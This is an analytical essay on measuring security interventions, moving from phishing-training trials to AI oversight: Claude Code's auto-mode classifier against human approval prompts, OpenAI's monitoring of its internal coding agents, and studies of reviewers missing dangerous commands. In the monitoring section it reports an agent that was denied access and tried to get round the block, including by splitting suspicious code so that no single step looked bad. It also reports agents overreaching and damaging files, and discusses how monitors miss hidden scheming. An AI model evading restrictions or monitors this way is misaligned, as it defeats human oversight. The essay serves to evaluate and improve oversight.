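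Lain and colleagues overinterpret a null result when they write that enforcing training "does not help". They base this on the group that got only the warning email, where training became mandatory after a second failure. Of the 21 employees in that group who failed at least twice, 2 failed a third time, compared with 10 of 40 in the group that got nothing. The difference is not significant, but it favors mandatory training, and a comparison this small could have failed to detect a substantial benefit. The comparison also isn't properly randomized, because the warning email had already changed who failed a second time.

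### Timing, enforcement and difficulty

Lain and colleagues suggest that some trials found no benefit because they waited too long between emails. If training works as a reminder, its effect should fade within weeks. The trials fit this explanation reasonably well. The benefit was clear in the two trials that tested people again after about two weeks, and small at UC San Diego Health, where the emails came monthly. *Phishing in Organizations* reports no benefit, with about two months between emails for most of the trial. Caputo and colleagues waited about three months before their second email and found no clear difference, though they compared training against a notice.

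These trials differ in many other ways, and none of them compared shorter waits with longer ones. A fading reminder also can't explain why trained employees did worse in *Phishing in Organizations*, since an effect that fades should end at zero. An employer could test whether the reminder fades by sending the second email to some employees after two weeks and to others after two months, with a control group for each wait.

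Another possible explanation is that people could skip the training. *Phishing in Organizations* tested only a page that employees could close, and its researchers left open whether enforced training would do better. Tóth and colleagues studied that question but had no untrained group. Rozema and Davis had an untrained group and mandatory training, so their result is some evidence that enforcement does not produce a large benefit. Bender and colleagues cite a study of 5,416 employees at a US healthcare institution, in which a mandatory program for people who had failed repeatedly did not make their failure rate fall faster. This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's because the program selected people based on their failures.

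Training may also work better on some emails than on others. In Rozema and Davis's trial, the effect of training was 9 to 10 points more favorable on hard emails than on easy ones. Part of that gap came from trained employees clicking more on easy emails, so training cut failures on hard emails by less than that. Rozema and Davis had predicted that interactive training would help most with easy emails. They consider the prediction unsupported, though the p-value for the overall pattern was 0.014, which would normally count as significant.

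An unexpected result based on perhaps 170 untrained people who received a hard-to-spot phishing email needs a second trial before anyone relies on it. At UC San Diego Health, training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the most effective lure.

### Reports of phishing

Click rates also don't measure whether people report phishing emails, which may be where training helps most. In Bender and colleagues' trial, the follow-up message raised the share of people who reported the second email from 7% to 10% among those who had ignored the first. Among those who had fallen for the first, feedback came with a larger rise, from 15% to 19%, but this was not statistically significant because the group was only about a ninth the size. Rozema and Davis found reporting rates of 9.7% with training and 8.9% without. The interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 2 points to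 a rise of 3.5, so training could have increased reporting by as much as the rise from 7% to 10% in Bender and colleagues' trial.

Extra reports can be valuable. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. In the last five months of the trial, employees used it to report 918 real phishing emails, which led the researchers to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. A second filter sorted the reports, leaving the security staff only about 1.5 emails a day to judge by hand. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month trial.

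Every participant had the button, so the trial can't show how much damage the button prevented. The trial compared ways of encouraging people to use it, and found that those who received positive feedback went on to report more. However, the analysis moved people who had reported only legitimate emails from the feedback group to the comparison group. These people had probably sent few reports, so moving them would make feedback look more effective than it was. In the Swiss trial, promising people a box of chocolates for a correct report did not significantly increase reporting.

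Few of these trials could have detected whether training led people to report phishing faster, which can matter even if they click just as often. In a 2026 discussion by Dawkins and Haney of NIST, three experts from universities and industry consider better ways to measure effectiveness, why many programs fail to change behavior, and how to make organizations more resilient.

### Comparing a tool with a cheap alternative

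Together, the trials modestly support telling people when they have fallen for a phishing test. Doing so seems to make them less likely to fall for another within the next few weeks. The trials provide little evidence that including a lesson with the notification helps much more, though they were too small to rule out a useful added benefit. None shows a benefit that lasts for months.

The largest clear effect in these trials came from email warnings rather than training. *Phishing in Organizations* also randomly assigned people to see a warning at the top of each simulated email. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a one-sentence warning clicked 1,427 times, or 64% less. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion reduced clicks to 1,289, which was not significantly better. In ordinary use, a filter would first have to recognize an email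 as suspicious, so the benefit would be smaller. Even so, an employer that compared training only with no intervention would not learn that a one-sentence warning might reduce clicks more.

The same applies to AI oversight. A company thinking of buying an automated action checker could randomly assign its agents' sessions to run with no safeguard, with a short fixed list of forbidden commands, or with the checker. Suppose the three groups are the same size and cause 50, 25 and 20 harmful incidents. The checker's maker could truthfully say that it prevents 60% of incidents compared with no safeguard. But it prevents only 20% compared with the list, which costs almost nothing, and the company should use that second figure to decide whether the checker is worth its price. The company would also need to compare false alarms.

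Other oversight interventions also have cheap alternatives. For example, a keyword search could be used instead of a monitor that reads transcripts with an AI model.

A trial still needs a group with no protection. Caputo and colleagues found that 34% of people failed again after a lesson and 36% after a notice, but without a group that received nothing, they could not tell whether both had helped or neither had. Similarly, a company that tested an expensive checker only against a cheap list could find them equally good and keep the list, even though neither prevented any harm.

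## Records from ordinary use

Most companies never run a trial, but they keep logs, which are automatic records of what people and software did. A phishing platform stores every email, click and report for years, and a company that deploys AI agents can store every command they run. Logs show how people behave at work, which laboratory tests can't. But companies usually don't choose at random who gets the intervention, and sometimes people get it because they failed, for example by clicking a phishing link.

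In embedded training, only employees who click on a simulated phishing email see a lesson. Comparing employees who have just had a lesson with those who haven't therefore also compares people who click with people who don't. Similarly, people who saw a doctor last week are more likely to be ill this week than people who didn't, but this isn't evidence that doctors make people ill.

### Seventeen campaigns at a university

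*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, is a careful attempt to solve this problem with statistics. The researchers used the logs of a large US research university that sent 17 simulated phishing campaigns to its faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. The data cover 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 employees, an average of about ten each. The researchers wanted to know how clicking on one email and receiving the lesson that followed changed an employee's chance of clicking on the next.

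Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for employees who had not clicked. Fixed differences between employees could largely explain this gap, so it does not show that the lessons backfire or that clicking becomes a habit. If a quarter of the staff always had a 28% chance of clicking and the rest always had a 5% chance, most of those who clicked on any given email would come from the careless quarter. Employees who clicked would then click on the next email 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.6% for those who did not, even though nobody's behavior had changed.

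Hydari and colleagues made two adjustments. One used weights to account for each employee's changing record. For each email, they estimated how likely the employee was to click, given their earlier clicks and reports, the number of emails they had received and the time since the last one. They then gave less weight to clicks that were likely given the employee's record and more to unlikely ones. If 12% of similar staff click on an email, for example, a click by someone with an estimated 30% chance gets a weight of 12/30, or 0.4, and a click by someone with an 8% chance gets 12/8, or 1.5. They weighted employees who did not click in the same way, and multiplied each employee's weights from one email to the next. After weighting, an employee's record should no longer predict whether they click, roughly as if clicks had happened at random.

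Simply holding the record constant would be worse, because it can hide part of a lesson's effect, as it probably did in the UC San Diego trial.

The other adjustment is for lasting differences between people. The model includes whether the employee clicked on the first email, their department and job status, how many emails they received, and the average features of those emails and lessons. It can also include a personal tendency to click that these variables don't explain. The table shows how the estimated effect of a click changes with the method.

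| Method | What it adjusts for | Effect of a click on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each employee only with their own average | Lasting differences, but with a known bias | −8.8 points |
| Simple model | Neither problem | +11.6 points |
| Model with lasting differences | Lasting differences | +1.4 points |
| Weighting | Changing record | +9.8 points |
| Weighting and lasting differences | Both, in part | +7.1 points |

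An employer that used only the first method would conclude that its lessons work well, but the method is biased. For example, an employee might click on two of ten emails, in random order. After a click, the employee clicks on only one of the other nine emails, so the chance of a click on the next one is 11%. After an ignored email, the employee clicks on two of the other nine, so the chance is 22%. The method would therefore find an 11-point benefit even if the employee learned nothing. The actual estimate of −8.8 points is slightly less favorable to the lessons than that.

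The choice of method changes the estimate by up to 20 points, and chance explains little of the spread in the table. The estimates of 1.4 and 7.1 have standard errors of only 0.2 and 0.3 points. The standard errors of the last three estimates are probably small, because the analysis includes 173,499 pairs of consecutive emails.

Adjusting for both problems gives 7.1 points, while adjusting for lasting differences alone gives 1.4. This may be partly because standard software could not combine the weights with the unexplained personal tendency, so the combined model leaves that tendency out. The 7.1 figure may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between people rather than an effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 7.1 as a plausible upper bound and 1.4 as a conservative lower bound.

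They also say that most repeat clicking reflects who employees are, and that lasting differences between them may account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect. That calculation uses the lower bound of 1.4 points. With their preferred estimate of 7.1, the two adjustments together remove only 39% of the simple model's 11.6 points. Even the range from 1.4 to 7.1 depends on the logs recording everything important that changes over time. If someone moves to a job with far more email from strangers and starts clicking more, the weights can't correct for the move unless the logs record it.

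### Separating the lesson from the click

Even if the true effect is a 7-point rise in the chance of another click, it wouldn't show whether the lesson helped, because everyone who clicked was shown one. Clicking might by itself raise the chance by 10 points, with the lesson lowering it by 3. Or clicking might raise it by 2 points and the lesson by another 5. The logs would look the same in both cases, and no statistical method can separate the effects of two things that always happen together. UC San Diego Health could separate them because it showed its control group an error page instead of a lesson.

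Hydari and colleagues suspect that the lessons embolden employees, who may learn from landing on a friendly page that clicking has no consequences. The researchers warn that more frequent testing could therefore backfire. In support, they report that a click raised the chance of another by 8.0 points among employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page, and by 6.9 points among those who closed it within ten seconds or let it time out.

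But employees chose how long to stay on the page. Someone who closed it at once may already have realized the email was a test, while someone who read it may have been completely fooled. At UC San Diego Health, people who finished an interactive lesson did better afterwards, so even the direction of the difference isn't consistent across comparisons of this kind.

The effect of a click also depended on how similar the next email was. It was 4.1 points if the two emails shared no persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11.1 points if they used exactly the same ones. People may repeat a specific mistake, or some employees may always be vulnerable to urgent emails and others to offers of money. Adjusting for how often someone clicks overall would not remove these differences between employees.

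The comparison between lessons may be the most useful result for an employer, because it includes only people who clicked. A click raised the chance of another by 6.2 percentage points when the lesson that followed had none of the design features the researchers coded. The increase was 1.3 points when the lesson explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and about zero when it also urged people to report phishing.

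These results are a good reason to test such lessons, but they don't show that the wording made the difference. Each lesson was paired with one email, so employees who saw different lessons had also fallen for different lures. The lessons about emotion only followed emails that aroused curiosity, and in the same data, people who fell for those emails were less likely to click again. An employer could test whether the wording matters by sending everyone the same email and randomly choosing which lesson each person sees.

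### Records of real incidents

Few studies measure security incidents instead of clicks, but *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021) did so with data on 7,089 firms. It related the number of incidents at each firm to the time spent on training, the number of people trained and the use of outside contractors, and found fewer incidents at firms with more training.

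The outcome is much closer to what an employer cares about, but the firms chose how much to train. As with the insurance industry's data on breach claims, this selection effect could make training look better than it is. Other biases could make it look worse, since a firm may order extra training because it has just had an incident, and trained staff may notice and report incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded. The correlation is some evidence for training, but it can't show how much of the difference training caused.

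### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

AI companies have much better logs than most employers, since they can often see every action an agent took and what the user asked for. In its August 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic used such logs to argue that the classifier leads to fewer harmful actions than asking users for permission.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not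 explicitly requested.

This is better evidence than a count of blocked actions because it comes from real sessions and measures serious harms. But users chose the mode, and the safety pipeline determined which sessions were included, so the two groups of sessions may differ in other ways. The gap between them would be impressive if they were otherwise alike.

Auto mode was optional at the time, and people who change their settings differ from those who don't. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published before auto mode existed, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If the people who chose auto mode were similarly experienced,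 they may have written clearer requests and stopped mistakes sooner, which would have reduced harm in their sessions in either mode. They may also have given the agent more ambitious work, which would have increased harm.

The kind of work matters at least as much. Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice will use manual approval in the sessions where an agent could delete production data. Sessions with manual approval would then have a higher rate of severe harm even if manual approval were just as good at preventing it, much as intensive care units have higher death rates than other wards.

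Commands can also run without approval in manual sessions. By Anthropic's count, 5% of active users of the command-line version have a rule that lets any shell command run without asking, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. Auto mode ignores these rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. The comparison is fair as a test of auto mode against how people really use Claude Code, but it is weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

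### How sessions were flagged and graded

The post does not explain what causes the pipeline to flag a session, so the effect of flagging is unclear. If the pipeline flags every attempt at something dangerous, whether or not the attempt succeeds, the share of flagged sessions with real harm is a reasonable measure of how often each mode fails to stop a bad action. But if a denial by the classifier makes a session more likely to be flagged, false alarms would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lower its share of harmful ones. For example, if 63 of 1,000 flagged sessions are harmful, adding 1,625 harmless ones would cut the share from 6.3% to 2.4% without preventing any harm.

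The post also leaves out how many sessions there were in each mode and how many of them were flagged. Without those totals, nobody can calculate the harm per session. The table shows why this matters, using invented numbers except for the two percentages.

| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 96 (2.4%) |
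| Such sessions per 100,000 | 63 | 96 |

In this invented example, a smaller share of flagged sessions are harmful in auto mode than in manual mode, but auto mode has about 50% more harmful sessions overall. This happens whenever auto mode sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4). Auto mode sessions might well be flagged more often because they can run for longer, giving the agent more chances to do something suspicious. If they are instead flagged less often, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears in the published figures. Auto mode could also cause less harm per task in the invented example if each session got twice as much work done.

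These calculations all exclude harm in sessions that the pipeline failed to flag. If the pipeline misses a larger share of the harm in one mode than in the other, even the full totals would give the wrong comparison.

The totals would also show how precise the result is. A gap between 6.3% and 2.4% would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, but could easily do so with 100. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, but this adds less evidence than it seems to if each level includes all the more severe cases, because the same sessions are then counted several times.

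Using a model as the grader makes it practical to score many sessions, and it is sensible to apply the same scales to both modes. But the grader and auto mode's classifier have to make a similar judgment about what the user wanted. In Anthropic's earlier tests, most of the misses it examined occurred because the classifier treated an action as approved when it was not. If the grader tends to make the same mistake, it will score some of the harm that gets past the classifier as requested by the user, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Human reviewers could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each came from.

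Anthropic could now make a better comparison with the same kind of records. On August 14, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans but left it optional for Enterprise customers. It could measure how much serious harm per 1,000 sessions changed on the affected plans after that date, whichever mode people used, and compare that with the change among Enterprise customers. Individual users' choice of mode would then affect the comparison much less, though a randomized rollout would be more convincing. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, but in an artificial setting.

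### What a monitor's alerts can show

OpenAI has reported that it uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and gives suspicious cases a category and severity level for staff to investigate. Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation led to one at the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming.

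That is at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 trajectories. This figure does not measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behavior to test the system, so the alert rate in ordinary work was lower. The count also leaves out everything the monitor missed or rated as less severe.

Individual alerts can still be very informative. An investigator who reads a flagged session can confirm that the agent did something wrong without needing a control group. In one case that Tarre describes, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting up suspicious code so that no single step looked bad. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. Confirmed alerts also give a minimum for the number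 of incidents and can show which kinds of problem deserve attention.

Records from ordinary use can't provide a miss rate, because a list of alerts contains only the incidents that the monitor caught. The absence of any alert at the highest level could therefore mean that no agent schemed, or that one did and hid it successfully, since scheming by definition involves hiding.

OpenAI does offer one outside check. It says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, and the extra cases suggest that the monitor is a useful addition to staff reports. But the strength of the check depends on how many cases employees reported. If there were ten, a monitor that misses 26% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all.

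The incidents that employees report are also likely to be the obvious ones. Suppose agents cause 200 incidents, 50 obvious and 150 subtle, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 50 obvious incidents and 30 of the subtle ones. It has caught every incident that employees reported and 70 that they didn't, but it has missed 120 of the 200, or 60%.

According to Tarre, OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on real, open-ended work. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI notes that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

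Finding the miss rate requires searching for incidents without relying on the monitor. The most direct way is to have people closely read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert. Because incidents are rare, most of this reading will turn up nothing. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contains a missed incident, reading 1,000 of them gives only about a 10% chance of finding one. Reviewers can improve their chances by reading more of the sessions the monitor rated slightly suspicious, as long as they correct for this uneven sampling when they estimate the total number of missed incidents. They still need to read some sessions rated harmless, because those may contain the monitor's worst mistakes.

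A search also has to cover unmonitored work. OpenAI put this at less than 0.1% of traffic in March, mostly from unusual or local setups, but with tens of millions of trajectories, that could still be thousands of sessions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside examination of the system as it stood in July, intended partly to estimate how much of the agents' activity was monitored.

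OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the company was evaluating its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can show whether an updated monitor catches known problems, but only a search of current traffic can find real incidents that nobody has recorded. Two similar models may miss the same things, so if an AI model does the searching, it should differ from the monitor as much as possible, and people should check a sample of the sessions it clears.

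## Planted tests of human approval

Searching unflagged sessions for missed incidents is slow because real incidents are rare. A company can measure misses faster with planted tests, which insert harmless imitations of dangerous events into ordinary work to see whether anyone catches them. Simulated phishing is a planted test of employees. The equivalent for AI oversight is a permission prompt showing a dangerous command that will never run. The company knows how many of these commands it planted, so it can calculate reviewers' miss rate as the share they approve.

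### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

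The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
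| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the classifier judged each command, so this is a paired comparison, and one can't have had harder commands than the other. They made the same decision in 247 cases, which favor neither, so the evidence comes from the 806 disagreements. If people and auto mode were equally good at stopping these commands, the disagreements would have split about evenly. They split 800 to 6, which chance can't explain.

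Pairing also shows how much a person would add to the classifier. People caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The two totals could have been the same if people had caught all 116 or none. People might do better if they saw only a few difficult cases, but the study gives little reason to expect a tired reviewer to make up for the classifier's mistakes.

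### What the comparison leaves open

The testers had nothing at stake because they weren't working on their own code. Someone who thinks a command can only damage a disposable test environment may reasonably let it run, while a developer whose own database is at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% could be too high or too low for real developers, though the lack of stakes seems likely to matter more.

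The choice of commands also affects the result. In the tests described earlier, auto mode caught 94% of invented attempts to send out private data, 83% of real cases of an agent going too far, and 19% of the dangerous actions that followed Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. It tends to miss actions when it misjudges what the user has agreed to. A command that an experimenter swaps into a session probably has little to do with the user's request, so such mistakes would be rare. Auto mode's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and a different selection could have narrowed the gap considerably.

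Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used 20 about equally often, and auto mode's classifier always blocked 18 of them and always allowed the other 2, the classifier would have stopped about 90% of the 1,053. The 95% interval for its catch rate is about 87% to 91% if those count as 1,053 separate tests, but about 70% to 97% if they count as only 20. The human result would also depend on those 20 commands, though different people made the decisions.

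The study doesn't compare false alarms either. For that, Anthropic would need to report how many of the harmless requests the testers refused and how many auto mode would have blocked. Figures from outside the study suggest that auto mode would still do better. Its false-alarm rate in Anthropic's March tests was 0.4%, while ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. But some of those refusals are correct, and the figures come from different people doing different work.

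Finally, stopping a planted command prevents no harm, since the command was never going to run. The study provides good evidence that auto mode recognizes certain dangerous commands much more often than paid testers do, but it can't show how many incidents a company would avoid by switching to auto mode.

### Detection late in a session

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions got longer. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. For example, someone who approves everything without reading will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

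Selection alone could produce the whole decline, even if no one got tired. Suppose careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands throughout and hasty ones catch 3%. If half of the testers who see an early planted command are careful, the group catches 16.5% of early commands. If only 1 in 14 of those who see a late one is careful, the group catches 4.9% of late commands. That would be an extreme change in who remains, so selection probably explains only part of the decline.

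Auto mode's block rate stayed flat over the same sessions, which suggests that the late commands weren't much harder to recognize. Anthropic could separate fatigue from selection by having every tester work through at least 60 prompts and randomly planting the command near the beginning or the end. Careful and hasty testers would then be about equally common in the early and late groups.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

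Before this study, most of the evidence on how carefully people review agents came from approval rates. Anthropic reported in an August post that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in an earlier account of building auto mode. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concluded from the 93% figure that the human reviewer is "not functioning as a meaningful safety control".

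That conclusion may be right, but an approval rate can't establish it when most requests are harmless. If one of 1,000 prompts is dangerous and a user refuses 29 harmless ones, the approval rate is 97.0% if the user also refuses the dangerous one and 97.1% if the user approves it. The rise from 93% to 97% isn't clear evidence of growing fatigue either, because agents may be making fewer unwanted requests.

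Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which is more suggestive because attention may drop when requests are short and frequent. But people also reject plans for other reasons. A direct test would be to plant the same mistake, such as deleting a shared folder, in a plan for some users and in a single command for others. If people caught it in the plan but missed it in the command, the form of the request would probably be the reason.

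Users' accounts and behavior also suggest fatigue. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Even attentive people may be unable to judge a request from what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run. These reports can't show how often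 review works, because nobody files one when a prompt prevents damage. They do suggest that companies should test better prompts as well as ways to make reviewers more attentive.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help with requests that look harmless until one knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals what the file contains.

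The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the approval prompt, 20 to each. Every participant judged 12 requests, six of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
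| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the fuller prompts, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, rather than simply more suspicious. Hossain and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same people. Between the first row and the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by about 31 percentage points, while refusals of harmless ones rose by about 6.

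Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it better is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The fuller prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 minutes with the best version. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so nobody knows whether people would keep reading that carefully after a few weeks.

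### Supervising a personal assistant

Anthropic's testers and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study had to spot requests designed to be dangerous. An agent can also go too far in ways its user might welcome. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

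The result varied greatly by action. Of those 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The miss rate would have been 88% in a study that planted only the call and 21% in one that planted only the post. Approving the call also isn't obviously a mistake, because Yan counts any action the task didn't require as overreach, even though a user might be glad of the help.

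In another group, an AI model handled eight of the actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People approved 46% of the overreach referred to them. A checker that refers doubtful actions to a person can therefore catch every case of overreach, and the person may still approve almost half of them. Auto mode, by contrast, normally blocks the action and lets the agent look for another way.

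Before the day began, a third group wrote standing rules for which kinds of action the assistant could always take, never take or take only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of the overreach. The comparison with the other groups is weaker than a fully randomized one because Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone.

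### Confident reviewers who miss defects

People who supervise coding agents also have to judge finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

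Participants caught the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high after missing a defect as after finding one, so a company can't find out how well its staff review an agent's work by asking them. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

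Seeing a failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the defects varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but confirming it would take a larger trial. The brief effect resembles the phishing results, in which a reminder seemed to help for a few weeks at most.

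The table sets these results beside Anthropic's.

| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Malicious request | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Action beyond the task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

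People caught the smallest share in the study where danger was rarest, but the four studies in the table differ in too many other ways to establish that rarity was the reason. A fifth study shows that rarity can't be the only reason people miss danger. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. One agent recommended a malicious software package, for example, and another leaked information from the user's email. Each participant did three tasks, all of which contained an attack, but only 8.6% of those shown a general disclaimer at the start later reported noticing anything odd.

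These participants were asked to write a cover letter or choose a candidate, not to look for attacks, and frequent attacks don't help people who aren't looking for any. Stronger warnings raised the share who noticed something to 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The sizes of the three groups appear as about 100 each in one part of the paper and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so it is hard to tell how precise these rates are.

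### Why people miss rare dangers

The best evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from jobs in which people search for things that are almost never there. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags with a weapon was reduced from 50% to 1%.

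Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in real medical work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted mammograms in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in normal work.

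Many of the missed cancers were not especially hard to see. All six readers in the later session found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work. Besides how rare cancer was, the two settings differed in that the later readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. But Evans and colleagues point out that these differences should have made people try harder in the clinic, where they missed more.

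The main effect of rarity is that people want more evidence before they raise the alarm. If 997 of 1,000 mammograms are normal, a reader who dismisses a doubtful shadow will usually be right. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same shift in baggage screening. When threats are rare, people decide sooner that a bag is safe, look at fewer of the objects in it, and raise fewer false alarms.

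A developer reading permission prompts is in a similar position, because nearly every request is harmless and approving quickly is nearly always right. Reading commands differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ too. But if rarity has the same kind of effect here, Anthropic's 13.6% may be too high for ordinary work, because real dangerous commands are probably rarer than one per session. The testers' lack of stakes would bias the figure in the opposite direction.

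### How many tests to plant

A company that plants too many dangerous commands will make its reviewers look better than they are. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% in the session where half the cases had cancer. Hossain and colleagues' study has the same weakness, because half of its requests were malicious. Its comparison between prompts is still useful, but even with the best prompt, people would probably approve more than 24% of unsafe requests in ordinary use.

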